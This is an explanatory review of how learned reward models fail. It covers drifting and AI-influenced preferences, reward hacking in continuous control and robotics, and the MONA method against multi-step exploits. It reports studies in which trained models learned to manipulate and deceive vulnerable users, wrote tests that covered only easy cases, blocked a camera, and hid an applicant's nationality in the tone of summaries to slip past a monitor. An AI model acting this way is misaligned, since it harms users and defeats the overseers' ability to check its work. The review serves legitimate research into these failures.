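Developers fit a reward model to judgements that people made at a particular time about the behaviour they saw then. Even if the evaluators saw everything, later changes can make the model wrong. Training can move the policy towards behaviour that nobody compared. People's preferences can drift for reasons unrelated to the AI. The AI can also change the preferences of the people who judge it, as an insulin controller might if it seldom sounded its alarm and the patient came to see high glucose as normal. The usual remedy for all three is to collect new judgements and refit the reward model. This works fairly well when only the policy has changed, but it can fail when the AI has changed its evaluators.

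### Changes in the policy

As training proceeds, the policy's outputs become less like the ones that evaluators compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. When it scores an output too highly, training makes the policy produce more outputs like it, which researchers call overoptimisation. In iterated RLHF, developers respond by repeatedly gathering comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and training the policy again.

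*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much this helps. Wolf and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they simulated it with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which also labelled the comparisons in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the large model picked the better answer in each pair, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a newly trained small reward model. The table shows what Wolf and colleagues varied between rounds.

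| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward models | The latest only, the mean or minimum of all models' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small models; using the mean or minimum came close to pooling the data with larger ones |
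| Starting policy | The base policy from before RLHF, the last round's policy, or a blend | Restarting from the base policy was most reliable |

KL divergence measures how far each policy moved from the base policy. It is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. In the first round, policies that moved beyond a divergence of about 200 collapsed to a negative true reward. By the fourth round, policies at that distance kept a positive true reward under all three ways of combining comparisons, as long as each round restarted from the base policy.

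The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Each refit brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the policy's current outputs, which left less error for the next refit to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design, especially in policies far from the base policy. Restarting from the base policy also limits how much improvement can build up across rounds.

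Continuing from the last round's policy avoids that limit but gave worse results. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues say this happened because long training had made the outputs less varied. So a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that an earlier one damaged.

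Refitting may even preserve the errors it is supposed to remove. In iterated RLHF, the policy's outputs become the data for the next reward model, so they affect later scores as well as current ones. Ordinary training ignores this effect. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the reward that a policy would maximise if training took it into account. When the reward model minimises squared error against a true utility $U$, their result for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ simplifies to

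$$r_{\text{eff}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-k(x,y)\big(\hat r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big).$$

$k$ measures how strongly a correction to this response's score carries over to the policy's scores in general. If a response is overrated and $k$ is positive, the second term lowers its reward, because refitting the reward model on that response would correct the error and lower other scores too. Without this term, the policy moves towards overrated responses, and training the reward model on them can reinforce its errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In their tests with small networks, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility. Adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty prevented collapse in simulations and in a test with the small language model Llama-3.2-1B.

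The theory assumes that developers refit the reward model only on the current policy's outputs. The best design in Wolf and colleagues' experiment also kept every earlier comparison, which may partly explain why refitting did better there. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model in every training round, so that the reward model can keep up with the policy without complete retraining.

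### Preferences that drift

The simulated evaluator in Wolf and colleagues' experiment applied the same standard in round four as in round one, but real people are less consistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

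Suppose that preferences really have changed, and that developers hold comparisons from before and after. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary direct preference optimisation, a method they first released in 2024. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) by giving older comparisons exponentially smaller weights. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'\mid x_i)}\right).$$

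At time $t_i$, a person preferred response $a_i$ to response $a_i'$ for the prompt $x_i$. $T$ is the current time, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this training, and $\tau$ controls how closely the new policy stays to it. The expression in the large brackets is positive when training has raised the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected response's. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

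Son and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons per step. Eight numbers described each response. For the first 33 steps, the simulated evaluator's preferences depended on only four of them. Over steps 34 to 66, the preferences gradually shifted to depend on the other four, and they stayed that way for the remaining steps. Ordinary DPO was the least accurate at predicting preferences at step 101. The discounted version and a version that used only the last 33 or 50 steps reached similar accuracy, but the discounted version needed less training. Its final accuracy was stable for discounts between 0.5 and 0.9.

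The choice of discount is a trade-off between outdated data and too little data. With $\gamma=0.9$, a comparison from step 67, the first after the drift ended, is 33 steps older than the newest and keeps about 3% of its weight. Comparisons from before step 67 together make up less than 3% of the total. But all the weights add up to only

$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots\approx\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

steps' worth of data, or 200 of the 2,000 comparisons. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total rises to about 63 steps' worth, but more than half of it comes from before the drift ended.

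For policies of a simple mathematical form, Son and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost by learning from old preferences. They set

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

where $B_T$ limits the total distance that the preference parameters move and $d$ is the number of parameters. In the synthetic experiment this gives about 0.94. More drift calls for a lower discount, so that the policy forgets faster. The formula requires a known limit on the drift, which developers would seldom have. The guarantee also improves slowly, since halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons, against four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

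They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on data with simulated drift. When the labels moved gradually from typical US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, the discounted method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for methods without a discount. Giving the model the date of each comparison hardly helped. The discounted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when most labels had flipped shortly before the end, and disappeared when few had.

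Preference drift and policy shift call for different treatment of old data. Pooling every comparison worked best for Wolf and colleagues because only the policy had changed, so the old judgements were still correct. When preferences drift, pooling fills the data with judgements that people no longer hold. Discounting comparisons by age alone can't distinguish the two cases, so it throws away useful evidence about old behaviour if preferences have stayed the same.

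New answers aren't always better than old ones. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants moved towards simpler decision rules that used fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on the answers of the least consistent participants made 5% to 16% more errors than models for consistent ones. A newer answer deserves more weight if the person has reconsidered how much a patient's age or dependants should matter, but not if they were just tired. We can seldom tell which happened from the choices alone.

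### Preferences that the AI changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where the AI's own actions change what people want. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state $\theta$ is everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together:

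$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

An engineer can handle a diabetic patient's changing physiology by adding it to the state. When a person's preferences $\theta$ change, an engineer can add them to the state too, but someone must still decide whether to evaluate the AI's actions by the preferences the person had before the change or after it.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material and rates it −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it +100. Doing nothing earns 0 and returns him to his original state. A developer who assumes that Bob's preferences are fixed will simply add up the ratings he gives at each step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for all $H$ steps, the total is

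$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2).$$

This is positive whenever the run lasts at least three steps, so the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The developer never meant to reward a change in Bob, but the objective creates that incentive by adding ratings from two different reward functions as though they came from one.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. Short horizons cause other problems. In another example, a system that considers only the next step will choose clickbait because it gets a good rating immediately, even though it makes the user trust later recommendations less.

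The developer could instead learn Bob's preferences once and keep using them. This works if the reward model captures his original preferences, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and will try to convert him back if he loses interest. Fixed preferences can also lead a system to change someone's life. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

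Each of the eight notions of alignment in the comparison fails in at least one example. In the table, "inaction" means a policy of always doing nothing.

| Notion | What the policy maximises | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, with each step rated by the person as they are then | Converts Bob if the run lasts at least three steps |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$, with every step rated by the person as they are at the end | Converts Bob even in a one-step run, because his original view no longer counts |
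| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, with every step rated by the person as they were at the start | Can lock in Bob's conspiracy beliefs; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The average of $R_\theta$ over the cognitive states the person would have had under inaction | Still makes Derek a poet, since he would have kept his ambition |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave cognitive states to develop as they would under inaction | Rules out helpful influence, and often everything except inaction |
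| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the next step only | Chooses clickbait, and cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$, for one cognitive state $\theta^*$ that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose $\theta^*$, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every reward function must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, with no further improvement possible for one without a loss to another | Leaves only inaction in Bob's case |

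Existing systems resemble several of these. A recommender trained on clicks comes close to maximising real-time reward. Standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because people compare responses after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected their judgement. Son and colleagues describe their method as a mixture of privileged and initial reward, because it treats today's preferences as correct and applies them to future users.

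The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Real designers would have the harder task of learning all this. A larger model would not necessarily show them whether influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could also describe a different story in which the change seems desirable, so designers can't judge legitimacy from the mathematics alone.

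### What new feedback reveals about influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so the manipulation could easily go unnoticed in an audit of average behaviour.

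An assistant's behaviour also changes real people's preferences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and keen to build a relationship. Participants talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But by the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. The experiment did not train a model on these ratings, but it shows that an assistant can change what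 people will ask for later, and that their first ratings overstate how much they will go on liking it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

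The ratings also depended on whether users recognised the assistant's influence. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs had an above-average share of positive ratings. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. Feedback can therefore penalise influence that people notice and regret, and reward influence that they accept.

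This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, users choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing from more responses did not change the rate of such answers much. This is better than the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but selecting with the model did not reliably reduce disempowering answers.

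Retraining on newer feedback can correct a reward model that misjudges a new kind of output and, with suitable weights, can follow a preference that has drifted. But if Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his new ratings will accurately reflect that he wants conspiracy theories, so a reward model fitted to them has no prediction error to correct. The ratings don't show whether Bob would endorse the way his preferences changed, and collecting more of them wouldn't show it either.

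Asking people later can help in some cases. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for methods that account for when people make a judgement, because ratings given during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. Relationship-seeking models became less appealing over time in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which supports this. But most of the users Sharma and colleagues found acting on false beliefs still held those beliefs, so their later ratings would probably have been just as favourable. Randomised trials like Kirk and colleagues' compare people who used different versions of an AI, so they can establish that the AI changed what people want. Kirk and colleagues had to measure well-being separately to find out whether the change was good for them.

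## Do continuous or finer actions make a learned reward easier to exploit?

Even if evaluators see everything and their preferences never change, a reward model fitted to their judgements will be slightly wrong about most actions. Training tends to find the actions that the model overrates, and the largest error is likely to be bigger when there are more distinct actions to choose from. In experiments, though, the worst failures have come from errors that cover whole kinds of behaviour, which a policy can often find without fine control, so continuous actions may be less risky than their infinite number suggests.

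### Searching over errors

Suppose that $n$ actions are all equally good, and that the reward model's error on each one is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy picks the action with the largest error $\varepsilon_i$, which on average is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le n}\varepsilon_i\Big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

The bound is about $2.1\sigma$ for ten actions, such as a single dose with ten levels, and $5.3\sigma$ for a million, such as a robot arm with six joints and ten levels of torque per joint. If an action consists of $d$ quantities with $k$ distinguishable levels each, then $n=k^d$ and the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2d\ln k}$. Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 increases the bound as much as doubling $d$.

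The effect is weaker when the reward model's errors vary smoothly across actions. A model that overrates a dose of 2.00 units of insulin will usually overrate 2.01 units by almost the same amount, so dividing the range more finely adds hardly any new errors to find. The bound still holds when errors are correlated, but the largest error may be far below it.

A larger set of actions also includes better ones. If the actions' true values vary as much as the errors in the learned reward, and independently of them, then on average half of the chosen action's apparent advantage is real. Adding actions then raises both the true reward and the amount by which the learned reward overestimates it. The true reward falls only if extreme errors are more common than in a Gaussian distribution or are concentrated on bad actions.

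### Rounding a car's acceleration

Pan and colleagues tested finer actions directly in 2022, as part of a wider study of how more capable agents exploit bad rewards. They used four simulated environments and nine proxy rewards, which they wrote by hand instead of learning from judgements. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the goal differently, and one measured it on only part of a road network. For each proxy, they trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, the largest being a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

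| Environment | Actions | Proxies | Proxies for which the true reward fell | Sudden falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of each controlled car (continuous) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Blood glucose | Insulin dose (continuous) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| COVID response | Tighten, relax or keep restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 18 moves and shots | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The true reward fell for four of the five proxies with continuous actions and one of the four with discrete actions. This is weak evidence about continuity, because the environments and proxies differed in many other ways. The glucose result also depends on whose goal counts as the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, so larger networks gave safer but more expensive treatment.

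The best-known example involves cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway flowed freely and greatly outnumbered those stuck on the ramp. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions and warn that developers who extrapolate from smaller models would miss them.

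To test action resolution, they kept the network size fixed and rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell. This only partly fits the search argument, which predicts that the proxy reward would also rise. The result comes from one traffic environment, and the most striking exploit there, stopping on a ramp, needs no fine control, so coarse actions might not prevent it.

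Two related tests varied other capabilities. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly while the proxy reward showed no clear change. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered it under the same proxy. Reward hacking also didn't require an obviously bad proxy, since the proxy and true rewards had a clear positive correlation in every case Pan and colleagues checked except the merging example.

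### Rewards learned from comparisons

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied learned rewards in three simulated robot tasks with continuous actions: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. For each task, they used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy on that model.

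| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the bad policy got a higher learned reward than the good one, so the problem was the learned reward, not policy training.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. By spinning, the policy reached speeds that the comparisons had not covered, where even a small weight produced a large reward. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training data. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling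 as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

These errors are smooth, so dividing the actions more finely would not make them much worse. The damage occurred because the quantities involved could go well beyond their values in the comparisons. Tien and colleagues did not test discrete-action versions of the tasks, so their results don't show how much continuity contributed.

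Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal with reaching but not with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs. When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

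### Robot reward models in 2026

Newer reward models for robots score a video of the robot against a written instruction, so developers don't need to write a reward for each task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of these models with people's rankings of real robot runs. When the task was to pick up and place an object, the models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs. When the robot had to use a tool, they matched on only 52% to 62%, and guessing would match on 50%. In one example, the instruction was to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

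Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data. They put examples of failed runs in one model's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failed runs raised it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. But collecting robot failures is expensive and can be dangerous.

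Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. In at least three quarters of the tasks, the best models gave the highest final score to the most complete run. They were much worse at noticing when a robot lost progress during a run. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best combined score for detecting these setbacks, but it caught only 24% of them, and 74% of its alarms were correct. When it was shown two frames at a time instead of the whole sequence, it caught 36%, but only a third of its alarms were correct.

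Liang and colleagues also collected failures that look like successes, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. Three models gave at least half of these runs a final score typical of a completed task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar mistake by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave a perfect score when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel it should have been on.

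How much these errors matter depends on how developers use the scores. Choosing the best of several finished runs only requires scores that rank the runs correctly. Training a policy is more demanding, because the policy changes its behaviour in whatever way raises the score.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The robot's success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2. On a real robot, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8% before training, 24% after training with Robometer, and 10% after training with the completion signal.

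Both usual checks on a reward model would have missed this. Success rose during training, and Robometer generally scored successes above failures. Most failed runs achieved little and scored low, whereas opening the wrong drawer scored almost as high as opening the right one. Training with a penalty for departing from the original policy $\pi_0$ favours runs in proportion to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

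where $r(\tau)$ is the run's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. That average was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so both became more common at the expense of runs that achieved little.

Developers can therefore check for the problem before training by having people label a few hundred runs of the original policy. In a cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, the rate rose from 20% to 69%.

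They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated run, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Moving the wrong drawer then earned no reward. Success rose by 14 points, as much as with the completion signal, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 2 points. The fix did not measurably reduce performance, but it requires training in a simulator that can reset individual objects.

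### Staying close to a trusted policy

A more general repair limits how far training can move the policy from a base policy that behaves acceptably. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove when this protects the true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward. Then

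$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in how often they reach each state and take each action there. It is zero if they are the same and grows quickly when the new policy visits situations that the base policy rarely visits. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward improves by one standard deviation. The true reward must then improve by at least half a standard deviation if $\chi^2$ is 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement if $\chi^2$ is 4.

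RLHF normally uses a different limit, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to actions in each state. With continuous doses, this limit can miss the problem. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two limits in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. In the glucose environment, they swapped the rewards, making the cost of insulin the proxy and the patient's health the true reward. The table shows the best true reward from each type of limit, and numbers closer to zero are better.

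| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID response | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no limit | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| Proxy reward, limit on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, limit on states or on states and actions | −1.15 | −10.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

Both limits prevented the collapse. But the usual one brought essentially no improvement over the base policy in the glucose and COVID environments. The COVID policy has only three actions, so this weakness isn't specific to continuous control. Limiting the states visited gave about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose and about a fifth in COVID. Staying close to the base policy prevented the rest. Researchers still use these environments to test newer methods, including the one in *Robust Optimization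 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

This approach depends on a good base policy and an accurate measure of the distance from it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the original policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of runs, so staying close to it could not rule out that failure, and gentler training only slowed the failure's growth. Tien and colleagues penalised departures from the data used to train their reward model, using a second network to estimate the distance. Performance became even worse because the policy also learned to exploit errors in the penalty.

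Pan and colleagues looked for reward hacking after training with three detectors that measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a trusted policy. Depending on the task, a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 45% to 89% of the time, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

### Uncertainty penalties and coarser actions

Averaging $m$ reward models with independent errors divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt m$, so averaging six would reduce the bound for a million actions to a single model's bound for ten. But models trained on the same data tend to share errors. If the spoon approaches from the front in nearly all the data, all six models could learn to reward moving it behind the patient's head.

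A designer can penalize actions on which the models disagree, rather than averaging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among value estimates and among human ratings. In a ten-by-ten grid world with three traps that give a misleading reward, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6%. The observed reward fell from about 166 to 1.2, partly because the traps no longer contributed to it. In a smaller grid, where reaching the goal was worth 10, the true return improved from −19.8 to only −4.0.

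The ratings came from three simulated people, one of whom was designed to score the traps at random, so the ratings indicated which places the method needed to avoid. When the method used only disagreement among value estimates, trap visits in the smaller grid fell from 16 to 4. Singha also tested the method on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. Its return stayed near 110, while standard methods reached about 350, and Singha attributes their higher return to exploiting the physics simulator. The lower return is a success only if proper walking yields about 110, a figure Singha supports with a separately trained reference policy.

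Tian and colleagues doubt that uncertainty estimates can replace examples of failure, because developers have little basis for measuring how often a model mistakes a failure for a success if it has seen only successes.

Coarser actions are the most direct remedy under the search argument. Cutting a hundred levels to ten in one dimension lowers the bound from $3.0\sigma$ to $2.1\sigma$. But coarser actions make control less precise, and Fox and colleagues could not find a practical list of insulin doses. Even a small set of options may not prevent exploitation. In another version of their experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the robot's controller and let training choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs, each producing different behavior. Wrong-object failures still became more common in 11 of 20 training runs.

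## Does reward hacking get worse as tasks get longer?

In benchmarks published in 2026, agents did more reward hacking on longer tasks. Longer tasks are usually also harder, so it is difficult to tell whether length is the cause. Length does allow failures that are harder to spot than a single obvious mistake, such as a robot opening the wrong drawer. An agent can use early steps to make a high reward easier to get later, while each step looks harmless on its own. Evaluators also have to judge many actions before seeing the consequences, so they rely on predictions that the agent may be able to influence. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem.

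### Exploits that take several steps

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its developers reward it for valid tests and for code that passes them. The agent can make the second reward easy to earn by writing valid tests that cover only the easiest cases. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

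Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. At step $i$ of a run that ends at step $T$, it favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of where the action leads. It favours the action that maximises

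$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, but only if the overseer expects each step to help.

For example, suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being valid, and the agent's code then earns 1 point on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the easy tests lead to a total of 2 points and the thorough tests to 1.6, so training favours the easy tests. Under MONA, both choices earn 1 point when the agent writes the tests, so training favours neither. A small approval bonus for good coverage would then be enough to favour thorough tests, whereas ordinary training would need a bonus of more than 0.4 points.

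Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now. The theorem covers only the incentives that MONA training creates, so a model could still pursue later rewards because of habits it learned in some other way.

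### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In each, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards also shaped earlier actions.

The first environment was the test-writing task, with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Over ten training runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the agent's own tests but lower scores on a hidden set of thorough tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model already wrote good code, so the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

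In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time.

The agent from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and to base its decisions on the tone of those descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

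In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent from ordinary training still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty taught it to conceal anything.

The third environment was a gridworld in which the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in one box, as intended, while agents trained over longer horizons blocked the camera. This is direct evidence that training over longer horizons can cause reward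 hacking, though only in a toy world.

They then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at still longer horizons it blocked the camera. An intermediate horizon always gave good behaviour, even with large errors. In a real task, though, a developer who couldn't recognise the exploit would have no obvious way to find that horizon.

### When approval fails

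MONA rules out any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, including good ones. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can still find and fix most exploits.

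The method also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could write code that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to evaluate properly, but a very capable agent may be able to do serious harm even in a short step.

Approval can also bring back the original problem if it depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a separate model, which did not learn, make the decision from each summary, and they used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the separate model responded to it without being trained to. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who consulted a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly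 predict a high reward without mentioning that the designers would object.

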